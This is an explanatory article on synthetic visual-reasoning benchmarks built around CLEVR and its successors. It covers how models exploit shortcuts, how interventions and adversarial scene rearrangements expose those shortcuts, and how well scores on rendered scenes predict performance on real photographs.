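The procedure shortens the program from the innermost function outward, each time replacing the removed part with the whole scene. A shortened program may no longer pick out a single object, so every function accepts a set of objects, and `query_color` returns every color in that set.

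| What is left of the question | Objects it picks out | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What color is the cube behind the cylinder? | Large cube | Brown |
| What color is the cube behind something? | Large cube | Brown |
| What color is the cube? | Both cubes | Brown |
| What color is it? | All three objects | Brown and gray |

Only the last cut changes the answer. The effective question is therefore "What color is the cube?", which needs four functions instead of seven.

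This also helps researchers design interventions. Turning the small cube red makes "behind" necessary, because the two cubes no longer share a color. But the cylinder still doesn't matter, since the brown cube is the only cube behind anything. To make the cylinder matter, a researcher could also add a green sphere in front of everything else. The red cube would then be behind the sphere, and only the full program would return "brown" alone.

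Even in that scene, a model could ignore the word "cube", because the brown cube is the only object behind the cylinder. The procedure does not detect this because it never removes an outer step while keeping an inner one. Effective length therefore only partly measures how much of a question a model needs.

A question's effective length predicted errors much better than its full length did. On questions about an object's attributes, accuracy seemed unrelated to the number of functions in the original program, but every network made more errors as the effective question got longer. Someone who looked only at the original programs might have concluded that these networks had no trouble with long chains of reasoning.

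### Answering from an object's place in the image

Relations such as "behind" and "left" compare two objects, but a model can sometimes answer correctly by checking only one. One CLEVR question is about the purple cube in front of a yellow metal sphere. The lower half of the image contains only one purple cube, so a model can find it without looking for the sphere.

To find questions that a model can answer from absolute position alone, Johnson and colleagues changed `relate` to ignore the object it receives and return everything in the matching half of the image. A question is of this kind if its program still gives the same answer after the change.

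The earlier five-object example fails this check. Its question was "What color is the cube that is behind the cylinder and right of the sphere?" If the middle of the scene is also the middle of the image, the red and blue cubes are in the back half, and the cylinder, red cube and brown cube are in the right half. Only the red cube is in both halves, so a model that looks for "the cube at the back right" answers correctly. Both conditions in the question are necessary to identify the cube, but a model can replace them with positions in the image and never compare any objects.

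When Johnson and colleagues left out all questions of this kind, the best network did much worse on questions about attributes. On counting questions with spatial relations, no network beat the one that was given only the text. On existence questions, none beat the program that always gave the most common answer. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the networks had not learned what the spatial words mean.

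### Swapping the colors of cubes and cylinders

These checks test for shortcuts in individual questions. A model may also learn a shortcut from a correlation across the whole training set, and breaking that correlation tests for it.

CLEVR-CoGenT, a variant of CLEVR, correlates color with shape in its training images. Every cube is gray, blue, brown or yellow, and every cylinder is red, green, purple or cyan. One test set keeps these palettes and the other swaps them. Spheres can have any color under both arrangements.

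The best network of 2016 correctly answered 85% of questions about the color of cubes and cylinders, but only 51% after the two shapes swapped palettes. Its accuracy on the color of spheres hardly changed, so it could still recognize all eight colors. It must have been using an object's shape to help decide its color. It was also using the color in the image, because a network that gave cubes and cylinders only the colors they had in training would have scored 0% after the swap.

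Accuracy on questions about material fell less, from 90% to 81%, even though each material still appeared on every shape. Later models were almost perfect on ordinary CLEVR, but Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj report that many of them still became substantially less accurate when the palettes changed. More detailed training on the question programs and extra training data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

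### A gray cube as a false clue

In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) planted false clues in two of the three classes of rendered scenes in their dataset, CLEVR-Hans3. The first class requires a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is gray in every training image of this class, but its color is random in the test images. The second class requires a small sphere and a small metal cube. The sphere is always metal in the training images but can be rubber in the test images.

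The validation images contain the same false clues as the training images, so comparing them with the test images shows how much a model depends on the clues:

| System | With the false clues | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Image network | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| Image network, trained to focus on the right objects | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Object-based system | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| Object-based system, trained to use the right attributes | 100% | 91.3% |

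From the first column alone, the image network appears to have nearly solved the task. Training it to focus on the right objects hardly helped, because the false clue is a property of one of those objects. The large cube is the right place to look whether the network uses its size or its color. Masks can therefore show that a model used the right object without revealing that it used the wrong property.

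The object-based system turns the image into a table of objects, which a second network classifies. It still relied on the false clue, because the table lists "gray" like any other attribute. Stammer and colleagues trained the second network to base its decisions on the attributes in the true rules, which raised its score to 91.3%. When they also gave it correct tables, its score was nearly perfect.

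A blunter correction was to tell the system never to use gray. This raised its accuracy on the first class from 53.0% to 83.5%, but its overall accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, so its accuracy on the other classes must have fallen. Both scores on the first class varied by eight to ten points between training runs.

*Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (2021) shows that the images contain enough information to classify them. Its system received the three class rules as logic programs and only had to apply them. It scored more than 98% with and without the false clues. The hard part was learning the right rules from misleading examples.

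### Longer trains and unfamiliar combinations

Helff and colleagues trained V-LoL's systems on trains with two to four cars, then tested them on trains with seven. Almost all did much worse on the longer trains. For the numerical rule, the extra cars shouldn't matter, because only the second and third cars can affect the answer.

Longer trains can also make a shortcut work better. One condition of the complex rule makes any train with three differently colored cars eastbound. If the five colors are equally likely, about 98% of seven-car trains have at least three colors. On a test split evenly between eastbound and westbound trains, a model that only counted colors would score at least 99%, compared with at least 88% for four-car trains. A good score on long trains would therefore be weak evidence that a model had learned the rest of the complex rule.

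In another test, Helff and colleagues kept the trains the same length but combined their attributes at random. The three image classifiers had been trained on images that follow the conventions of Michalski's original drawings, where some features appear only on short, closed cars. On the new trains, the scores of all three fell to nearly 50%, the level expected from guessing.

More training data widened the gap, and with 10,000 images the classifiers did best on familiar trains and lost the most on new ones. We would expect this if the extra images contain the same correlations, because training on them would reinforce the shortcut. Helff and colleagues don't identify which correlations the networks used, but the colors that may appear only on short, closed cars are an obvious candidate.

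### Swapping loads and removing roofs

The tests so far compare different sets of scenes. An intervention instead changes one thing in a scene and renders the scene again, so everything else can stay the same. Helff and colleagues tried two interventions on trains labeled with the Theory X rule, which makes a train eastbound if it has a short, closed car or a barrel somewhere behind a golden vase.

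The load swap started with westbound trains that had a barrel in front of a golden vase. Exchanging the two loads makes the trains eastbound, and ResNet's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 30.0%. The roof removal started with eastbound trains that had a vase in front of a barrel, both in cars with closed roofs. Removing every roof from the trains leaves them eastbound because the loads haven't moved, but ResNet's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 29.4%.

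The results are easier to interpret as the share of trains each system classified as eastbound. For a system that had learned the rule, this share would rise from 0% to 100% after the swap and stay at 100% after the roof removal.

| System | Before and after the load swap | Before and after the roof removal |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 14.6% → 30.0% | 99.4% → 29.4% |
| EfficientNet | 15.9% → 45.9% | 99.7% → 49.4% |
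| Vision Transformer | 20.6% → 49.5% | 98.9% → 51.1% |
| αILP | 0% → 100% | 99.8% → 100% |
| Aleph with the image parser | 0.2% → 98.0% | 99.8% → 100% |
| Aleph with true symbols | 0.0% → 98.2% | 100% → 100% |
| Popper with the image parser | 9.5% → 11.0% | 99.6% → 54.9% |
| Popper with true symbols | 4.3% → 3.6% | 100% → 36.1% |

Swapping the order of the loads made two of the image classifiers, EfficientNet and the Vision Transformer, call about 30% more of the trains eastbound, so their scores of nearly 50% after the swap don't mean they were guessing. The effect on ResNet was about half as large. EfficientNet's results after both interventions varied by about 24 points between training runs, so networks with the same design and similar scores on ordinary trains must have learned different things.

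Popper's result with true symbols is the most informative. Popper received perfect descriptions of the trains, but the order of the loads made almost no difference to its answers, while removing the roofs changed nearly two-thirds of them. Helff and colleagues don't report the rule it learned, but judging from its answers, the rule probably relied mainly on short, closed cars and ignored the order of the vase and the barrel. Such a rule could still label most ordinary trains correctly.

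Popper received no images, so its incomplete rule can't come from misreading them. If few of the trains it learned from required the second half of Theory X, it could fit most of them without learning that half. A network trained on images of similar trains could learn the same incomplete rule, and more accurate perception would not correct it. ResNet's failure on the swapped trains is therefore weak evidence that it can't distinguish which load is in front.

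Popper scored higher with the parser after both interventions, rising from 3.6% to 11.0% and from 36.1% to 54.9%. Errors in the descriptions probably led Popper to learn a different rule, or to apply the wrong rule less consistently, so subtracting one score from the other would misleadingly suggest that poor perception helps. Aleph, which seems to have learned nearly the right rule, scored only 0.2 points lower with the parser after the swap.

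Removing roofs is an imperfect test of the image classifiers because some kinds of car are always closed in Michalski's drawings, so the change may create cars absent from the training images. Some of the drop could come from these unfamiliar cars rather than from an incomplete rule. Swapping loads has less of this problem because it moves familiar loads between cars, although some loads may be more common in short cars than in long ones.

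### Searching for arrangements that fool a model

The V-LoL interventions test shortcuts that someone thought of in advance. *Measuring CLEVRness* describes a way to search for failures automatically, using a second network that learns to rearrange CLEVR scenes:

1. The second network receives the symbolic scene and the question, and chooses how far to move each object.
2. A program checks that the new arrangement follows CLEVR's placement rules.
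3. Another program runs the question on the new scene, and rejects the arrangement if the correct answer has changed.
4. Blender renders the scene, and the model under test answers the question again.
5. The second network gets its largest reward if a correct answer has become wrong.

It never sees the inner workings of the model it is trying to fool. The researchers trained it separately on small groups of questions and also tried moving objects at random, with up to 5,000 attempts per question. The table shows average results for groups of ten questions:

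| Model | Original scenes | Random rearrangement | Learned rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation network | 93.2% | 92.7% | 80.5% |
| FiLM | 96.2% | 95.8% | 84.0% |
| MDETR | 99.7% | 99.7% | 93.7% |
| Transformer given the symbolic scene | 96.8% | 96.5% | 89.3% |

Random rearrangement had almost no effect, so a larger test set of the usual kind would probably not have revealed these failures. They are rare, but a search can find them. The search gets harder when one network has to handle more questions at once. FiLM still scored 93.8% with groups of 1,000 questions.

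Hard-to-see objects can't fully explain why rearranged scenes fool models, even though CLEVR's rules allow objects to be mostly hidden. The model in the last row of the table received the true symbols and still lost 7.5 points, usually when objects stood close together. People also coped well with the new scenes. In a small check with 20 pairs of images, they recognized 91% of the cases in which the answer had stayed the same, including scenes that had fooled the models.

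Adding the rearranged scenes to the relation network's training data made the network only slightly harder to fool and slightly worse at answering ordinary CLEVR questions.

### Changing images for vision-language models

The models in these experiments are small and trained for one task. Recent work on vision-language models more often edits existing images, which makes it harder to know what the right response is.

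*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) gives examples of removing one object from a photograph. The model judged whether a sentence fit the picture, and the researchers measured how far the removal shifted its probabilities for the possible answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing some ducks shifted them by 0.996 for the sentence "Children running near ducks," which is sensible. Removing a person in the background shifted them by 0.997 for "The woman is wearing a vest." This is also sensible if that person was the woman, but otherwise the model was using something irrelevant, and the size of the shift can't distinguish the two cases. With a symbolic scene, a program could work out whether the answer should have changed.

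These examples were chosen for their large shifts, so they don't show how often models respond this strongly.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tests models on images edited to contradict what people would expect. It separately counts wrong answers that match the usual case, such as "four" for the number of legs on a dog edited to have five. In several areas, models still gave many such answers when they could compare the edited image with the original. The comparison often helped with counts and layouts, where the change was easy to spot. The paper also tracks vague and noncommittal answers, because a model can give fewer biased answers by hedging more, without getting any better at reading the image.

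CLEVR's symbols still make this kind of editing much safer. *VICO* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to train a vision-language model rather than to test one. A second model edits the scene graph, for instance by recoloring or adding an object, and a program then recomputes the answer and rejects ambiguous questions. The second model is rewarded most for edits that the first model answers correctly about half the time, so it learns to look for the first model's weaknesses. The same loop could test models, much like the search that rearranges scenes, but with changes to attributes as well as positions.

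Another check, which needs no new images, is whether a model's answers about the same object agree. If it counts five red cubes and three blue ones, it shouldn't answer that blue is the most common color. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, the answers of 12 open models about the most common colors matched their own counts for only 21.6% of objects, compared with 2.4% expected by chance. Their answers about the total number of cubes matched the sum of their own counts no more often than chance. The models must therefore have reached many of these answers without counting each color. The check doesn't show how they reached them, and answers that agree can still be wrong.

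### What passing an intervention proves

A researcher can test whether the order of two loads affects a model's answer by changing that order and keeping everything else the same, including the lights, which CLEVR's script moves at random by default. Many vision-language models also vary their answers between attempts, so researchers need to ask about each image several times to separate the effect of the change from chance.

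A useful test includes both changes that should affect the answer and changes that shouldn't. A model that always answers "eastbound" passes every roof-removal test, and one that reacts to any change at all could pass every load-swap test. It also helps to score each pair of images together, giving credit only when the model is right about both. ResNet's separate scores of 85.4% and 30.0% mean that it was right about both versions of between 15% and 30% of the trains, compared with the 25% that a coin flip would get.

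How much a pass shows depends on the number of scenes tested. If a model passes 300 randomly chosen interventions without an error, its true failure rate on interventions of that kind is probably below 1%. But the random rearrangements of CLEVR scenes found very few failures in models that failed much more often on rearrangements found by searching for errors. A low average failure rate may be enough to compare models, but it is weak evidence of how a model will do when someone is trying to fool it.

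A model can also pass after learning the wrong rule. Suppose it calls a train eastbound whenever the first vase comes before the first barrel. On trains with one vase and one barrel, this gives the right answer before and after every load swap. It fails on a train with a barrel in the first car, a vase in the second and another barrel in the third. Theory X makes that train eastbound because the last barrel is behind the vase, but the model would call it westbound. A researcher who thinks of this alternative rule can render such trains to test for it.

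## What a score says about other images

Few people care about rendered trains themselves, so researchers usually treat a score on them as evidence about a general skill, such as counting or judging spatial relations. That inference needs separate evidence, whether the score is low or high. For example, a model could pass every test on rendered trains and still misjudge which of two real trucks is in front.

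### Two arguments and their premises

The argument from failure goes like this:

1. The model gets many questions about simple rendered scenes wrong.
2. Any model with the skill would get such simple questions right.
3. Therefore, the model lacks the skill.

The argument from success needs one more premise:

1. The model gets nearly all questions about rendered scenes right.
2. Only a model with the skill could do that.
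3. A model that has the skill on rendered scenes also has it on other images.
4. Therefore, the model has the skill on other images.

The argument from failure is weakest at its second premise. A model may have the skill but fail because of how the scenes look, as when V-LoL's image classifiers lost accuracy on backgrounds they had not trained on. The wording of the questions can also cause failures. One CLEVR question asks for the size of a cylinder that is left of a brown metal thing that is left of a big sphere. Few people talk like this, and CLEVR's rule for "left" doesn't always match what a viewer would say.

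Researchers can check both possibilities. If a model correctly names the color and shape of every object in the same images, how the images look probably isn't the main problem. If it still fails when the question uses ordinary words and the prompt explains what "left" means, the argument from failure becomes much stronger.

Both assumptions behind the argument from success are doubtful because CLEVR's world is small and closed. It has 96 kinds of object, and its 70,000 training images show an average of 6.5 objects each. Each kind therefore appears about 4,700 times in the training set, and any given pair of different kinds appears together in about 300 images. A network can't memorize whole scenes because there are far too many, but it can learn a great deal that is true only of these 96 kinds of object. A model trained on the generator's output has also learned the generator's phrasing,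 camera angle and definition of "behind".

### How quickly CLEVR became easy

Johnson and colleagues warned against treating accuracy on CLEVR as the goal, and the warning soon proved justified. When they published the dataset in December 2016, the best networks answered about 70% of the questions correctly. Within a year, several systems had passed the human score of 92.6%, and by the end of 2018 the best score was 99.8%.

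Two of these systems are useful for testing the argument from success, because they learned from images, questions and answers alone, without seeing CLEVR's functional programs. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, let the question adjust the network that processes the image. That network produces feature maps, grids that record how strongly some visual feature appears at each place in the image. For every feature map, a second network reads the question and outputs two numbers, γ and β:

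new value = γ × old value + β

For a question about red objects, FiLM can use a large γ to strengthen a feature map that responds to red and a γ near zero to switch off an irrelevant one. FiLM scored 97.7%.

*Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018) introduced MAC, a model that works in 12 steps and scored 98.9% on CLEVR. In each step, MAC gives more weight to some words of the question, finds the matching part of the image, and combines the result with its memory of earlier steps. For "the sphere in front of the tiny blue block", it can find the block in one step and the sphere in the next.

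Hudson and Manning also report scores on questions that online workers wrote freely about CLEVR images. The images were of the same kind, so only the questions were new:

| System | CLEVR's own questions | People's questions | People's questions, after training on 18,000 of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text network without the image | 46.8% | 27.5% | 36.5% |
| Early network with attention | 73.2% | 50.4% | 57.6% |
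| FiLM | 97.7% | 56.6% | 75.9% |
| MAC | 98.9% | 57.4% | 81.5% |

From the early network to MAC, accuracy rose by 26 points on CLEVR's own questions but by only 7 on questions written by people, so most of the progress on CLEVR didn't carry over to new questions about familiar images. MAC was still better at learning the new questions. After training on some of them, it scored 24 points higher than the early network.

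Some of the drop is expected, because people used words and ideas that CLEVR doesn't contain. For example, they asked which ball was close to the purple cylinder, or which object was a different size from the rest. A fairer test of what a model learned from CLEVR would use only CLEVR's vocabulary.

### New combinations of familiar phrases

*CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) provides such a test. CLEVR questions identify some objects by position ("the cube left of the sphere") and others by a shared attribute ("the cube that is the same size as the sphere"). But the second kind of phrase appears only in certain types of question. There are no questions, for example, about whether a rubber object that is the same size as the gray cylinder is also the same color as a tiny metal block.

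Bahdanau and colleagues wrote seven new question forms like this one, with 3,600 test questions each, about images from CLEVR's validation set. Every word and every operation was familiar from training. They tested FiLM, MAC and Yi and colleagues' system. The example questions in this table are slightly reworded:

| New form | Answer | FiLM | MAC | Yi and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
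| Is there a cylinder that is the same material as the object left of the blue thing? | Yes/no | 93% | 99% | 98% |
| Is anything behind the cube the same color as the ball? | Yes/no | 62% | 77% | 97% |
| Comparison of two objects, one picked out by a shared attribute | Yes/no | 66% | 65% | 96% |
| The same, with the other object picked out by position | Yes/no | 66% | 66% | 95% |
| What color is the thing that is left of the red cylinder and the same size as the red block? | Attribute | 41% | 64% | 33% |
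| How many things are either cubes or cylinders of the same size as the red object? | Number | 34% | 75% | 70% |
| The same, with the first group picked out by position | Number | 35% | 70% | 50% |

Guessing gets about half of the yes/no questions right, so FiLM and MAC learned little that helped with the new comparisons. On every new form except the first, MAC scored 15 to 35 points lower than on the most similar CLEVR questions. Scores also varied a lot between training runs, by as much as 28 points for one entry in the last column, even though such runs would score almost the same on CLEVR.

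The last column is also evidence against the argument from failure. In Yi and colleagues' system, ordinary code does the reasoning, and the only part that had to learn in this experiment was the one that translates questions into programs. The system scored 33% because that part mistranslated questions with an unfamiliar structure, even though the code could still find objects of the same size.

The misreadings were also easy to fix. Bahdanau and colleagues added 36 examples of each new form to the training data. With the correct programs for those examples, the system scored 100% on all seven forms. MAC improved to between 81% and 99%. If a few dozen examples of each form can raise a score from 33% to 100%, the low score is very weak evidence about whether a system can reason about a scene.

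### The same method on photographs

Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, tested MAC on their dataset of questions about 113,018 photographs.

| | CLEVR | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 28 | 1,878 |
| Text network without the image | 46.8% | 41.1% |
| MAC | 98.9% | 54.1% |
| People | 92.6% | 89.3% |

MAC scored 6 points higher than people on CLEVR and 35 points lower on GQA. Adding image input to a text-only network raised its score by 52 points on CLEVR but only 13 on GQA. On GQA's open questions, such as "What animal is in the box?", MAC got 39% right and people got 87%. Mistakes in GQA's human-made scene graphs can't explain most of the gap between MAC and people, since people would lose points to them too.

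Hudson and Manning trained a new copy of MAC on GQA, so the result tests MAC's design, not the copy trained on CLEVR. It shows that a design that learns CLEVR almost perfectly can be mediocre at learning about photographs. They attribute this to CLEVR's small number of objects and properties, which they think lets a network memorize all the combinations.

A change in the questions can lower a score as much as a change in the images, so CLEVR's rendered images are not the only reason scores carry over badly. Hudson and Manning also trained MAC on the human-written questions of the VQA dataset. It scored 68.3% on VQA and 39.8% on GQA, although both datasets contain everyday photographs. The copy trained on GQA lost much less when tested on VQA, where it scored 52.1%.

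### Cubes and living rooms in one test

The CLEVR and GQA results differ in their images, questions and vocabulary. *CVT-Bench* (Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to changing only the images. It has 5,703 questions about 100 scenes rendered with CLEVR's code, and 6,130 about 100 real indoor scenes from 3DSSG, a collection of annotated 3D scans. Both sets use the same procedure for generating and scoring questions, except that questions about the real rooms can also involve "above" and "below".

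A model gets one view of a scene and has to work out how two objects would be arranged from another viewpoint. Suppose a cube is to the left of a cylinder and behind it. From the opposite side of the scene, the cube would be to the right and in front, so each word turns into its opposite. A quarter turn is harder because left and right become front and behind, in an order that depends on the direction of the turn. The questions cover eight directions, a repeat of the original view and a view from above.

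Several relations can be true at once, so Vellamcheti and colleagues score answers with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's stated relations that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct relations that the model stated. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the correct answer is "left and behind" and the model gives only "left", its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67.

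Five models were each tested with three kinds of input: the image, a text list of the objects with their bounding boxes, and the same list with the relations in the original view added. The average scores, out of 100, were 82.1 on the rendered scenes and 73.7 on the real rooms. In a small study with three people and about 180 questions of each type, the people scored 84.9 on the rendered scenes and 81.8 on the real rooms, while the models averaged 79.9 and 70.7 on the same questions when given images. The models therefore scored about 9 points lower on the real rooms than on the rendered scenes, while people scored only about 3 points lower.

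Most of the gap between rendered scenes and real rooms remained when the models were given text instead of images, which suggests that the clutter and varied appearance of real rooms were not the main cause. Averaged over the five models, the gap was 9.2 points with images, 10.2 with the list of boxes, and 5.8 when the list also gave the original relations. One likely reason is that all of CLEVR's objects stand on flat ground, where a box lower in the image usually means a nearer object. That rule often fails in a room with shelves and tables.

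Someone who had tested these models only on rendered scenes would have overestimated how well they handle real rooms, but would have correctly predicted what makes the task harder. Quarter turns were harder than half turns in both sets. On rendered scenes, models got 57% of answers exactly right for quarter turns and 82% for half turns, compared with 38% and 53% on real rooms. Vellamcheti and colleagues also put up to 20 scenes into one prompt to see whether models would confuse them. This lowered the average F1 by 21 points on rendered scenes and 20 on real rooms.

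They also checked whether all of a model's answers about a scene could be true together. When each prompt contained one scene, the answers were consistent for 46% of the rendered scenes and 35% of the real rooms. With several scenes per prompt, these rates fell to 11% and 10%.

### Do models rank alike?

Someone choosing between models needs to know which does better on real images more than how high each one scores. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how similar two rankings are. To calculate it, rank the *n* models on each test, take the difference *d* between each model's two ranks, and square it. Then:

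ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Vellamcheti and colleagues don't report a rank correlation, but it can be worked out from their scores. These are the F1 scores from images, with one scene per prompt:

| Model | Rendered scenes | Real rooms | Rank, rendered | Rank, real | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
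| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.2 | 82.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.3 | 74.3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 73.3 | 61.6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.5 OS | 71.8 | 62.8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.0 | 62.9 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. With only five models, this is weak evidence that the two rankings are related. Of the 120 ways to order five models, 21 match the first ranking at least this well, so two unrelated tests would agree at least this closely about 18% of the time.

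The scores in the table seem to agree more closely than the rank correlation suggests. The rankings differ only in the order of three models, which are within about 2 points of each other on both tests. Rank correlation treats a swap between models with nearly equal scores the same as a swap between models 20 points apart. The ordinary correlation coefficient, which uses the scores themselves, is 0.97, mostly because Gemini is far ahead on both tests. Averaging each model's score over the three kinds of input gives the same order for rendered scenes and real rooms, but two of those inputs contain no image, so this agreement is only partly about images.

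Perrault, Takiar and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *RealityBench*. They used Blender to render scenes from solar panel installation and car repair, and added missed focus, hand shake and sensor noise to imitate phone photographs. For three types of question, including reading a length off a tape measure, they also had real photographs. Across 22 models, the rank correlation between scores on rendered and real images was at least 0.63 for each type, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

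If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.63 means that the model that does better on the rendered images also does better on the real ones in about 72% of pairs, and worse in the other 28%. This is useful for narrowing down a list of models but not for choosing between the top two.

Perrault and colleagues knew of no earlier work that compared rankings in this way, and there seems to be very little. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) reports that models ranked the same on 50 photorealistic synthetic street scenes as on 50 photographs, though their agreement scores were lower on the synthetic scenes. In *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (2025), which tests whether models notice what stands out in an image, models generally did better on synthetic images than on photographs, often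 by 30–40%. But only one attribute varied in the synthetic images, while the photographs mixed several. A synthetic score can evidently underestimate or overestimate how well a model does on photographs, depending on what else differs.

A high correlation between a model's answers on real and rendered images doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on both. *BYO-Eval* (Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni, 2025) compared models' answers on real and Blender-rendered images, using a sample of 80. The correlation was above 0.9 for six of eight models, so each of those models' answers rose and fell together on the two kinds of image. But a model that counted every rendered chess set correctly and always counted one piece too few in photographs would have a correlation of 1, with 100% accuracy on the renders and 0% on the photographs.

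Arnould and colleagues also found that models that did well on rendered chess scenes often did badly on rendered poker scenes, where cards overlap and the layout is less regular. GPT-4.1 slightly overestimated large numbers of chess pieces and greatly underestimated numbers of cards. So even if a model's scores on rendered and real chess images matched perfectly, that would not show that it can count in general.

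### CLEVR as training data

All these comparisons assume that the rendered scenes are as new to a model as the real ones. This is no longer true for many vision-language models, because their developers train them on CLEVR-type data.

CLEVR-Math and Super-CLEVR appear repeatedly in published lists of training data. CLEVR-Math contains arithmetic questions about CLEVR scenes, such as how many objects are left after removing the red cubes. Super-CLEVR is a later CLEVR-style dataset with more varied objects. *POINTS* (2024) lists both among its instruction-tuning data, the examples that teach a model to answer requests. *Masking Teacher and Reinforcing Student for Distilling Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a set of 1.5 million examples that includes both, along with GQA. *MaD-Mix* (2026) trains on the public data used for LLaVA-OneVision, an open vision-language model, and lists both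 datasets along with the RAVEN puzzles.

Developers also use CLEVR-type questions in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. This requires many questions whose answers a program can check, and a CLEVR-style pipeline produces them. *Reason-RFT* (2025) trains a model this way on counting questions from CLEVR-Math. The million CLEVR scenes in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* were also training data.

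The companies behind the leading closed models don't list their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much CLEVR-type data those models were trained on. The same doubt can apply to open models. Kamali and Kordjamshidi, for example, didn't train InternVL2.5 on CLEVR before testing it, but its original training may have included CLEVR-type data.

Training data can spoil a test in two ways. The model may have memorized particular test questions and their answers, which a CLEVR-style pipeline can easily fix by rendering new scenes. The model may also have learned features of the generator, such as the eight exact colors, the gray floor, the rule for "behind", the 90 question families, and the fact that small numbers are the most common answers to counting questions. New scenes from the same program don't fix this, because they have all the same features.

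Searching the training data for copied text doesn't settle the matter either. This kind of audit, which Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj describe as common for recent benchmarks, looks for word sequences that appear in both the test and training data. Of CLEVR's 140,352 distinct test questions, 17,335 (12%) also appear in the training set, but they are about different images and often have different answers. Repeated wording therefore doesn't prove that a model memorized the answers, and a question with new wording can still come from a generator whose patterns the model has learned.

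A more direct test is to change the generator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 96% on the published test questions, 95% on fresh scenes from the same program, and 78% on fresh scenes with new shapes, a new camera angle and reworded questions. Memorized questions could explain about 1 point of the drop, and dependence on the generator up to 17. The changed scenes might also just be harder, so it helps to test people, or a model that has never trained on such data, on both fresh sets. *Reason-RFT* includes a similar test with 1,000 questions, which use the more varied objects from Super-CLEVR. Some combine addition with subtraction, which no CLEVR-Math question does.

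Training on CLEVR-type data makes a high score weaker evidence of a general skill, because the model has learned from the same narrow range of scenes. It also makes a low score stronger evidence that the model lacks some ability, since unfamiliar-looking scenes can no longer explain the failure.

### What the generator leaves out

CLEVR excludes several abilities by design, so even a perfect score from a model that had never seen a CLEVR scene before would not show whether the model has them.

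CLEVR has a fixed list of categories, so a model never has to recognize things from an open-ended range of possibilities. After cleaning up people's descriptions of photographs, Hudson and Manning still had 2,690 classes of objects, attributes and relations, and even these cover only what the annotators chose to mention. Adding more 3D models to a generator makes its list of categories longer, but the list is still limited to what someone put in.

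CLEVR also leaves out world knowledge, since Johnson and colleagues required that it not help with any question. People break this rule when they write their own questions about CLEVR images, and some of MAC's mistakes on those questions involved reflections or whether an object was stable. A generator could include such questions, but someone would first have to express the relevant physics in symbols or simulate it.

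A program that computes answers also needs exact definitions, which ordinary language often lacks. One task in RealityBench asks whether a photograph shows damage to a car from "about an arm's length", which a program has to turn into a distance. Perrault and colleagues treated anything from 1.5 to 3 meters as a gray zone, set similar zones for other vague wording, and didn't score models on the 43 images for which the verdict depended only on such zones. This sensibly avoids penalizing reasonable answers, but the test therefore doesn't measure how well a model handles the vague cases.

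Finally, CLEVR stores one correct answer per question, while people often disagree on the answer. Perrault and colleagues had six people judge whether rendered images met written requirements. Most of the raters agreed with the majority of the others on 76–92% of the images. The raters disagreed so much about license plates that were small but readable that the researchers dropped the question. On the remaining questions, the best models scored about the same as a single person (an F1 of 0.61 against 0.59). A pipeline could instead store the share of people who accept each image, but several people would then have to look at every image, which would bring back much of the work that computing the answers was meant to save.
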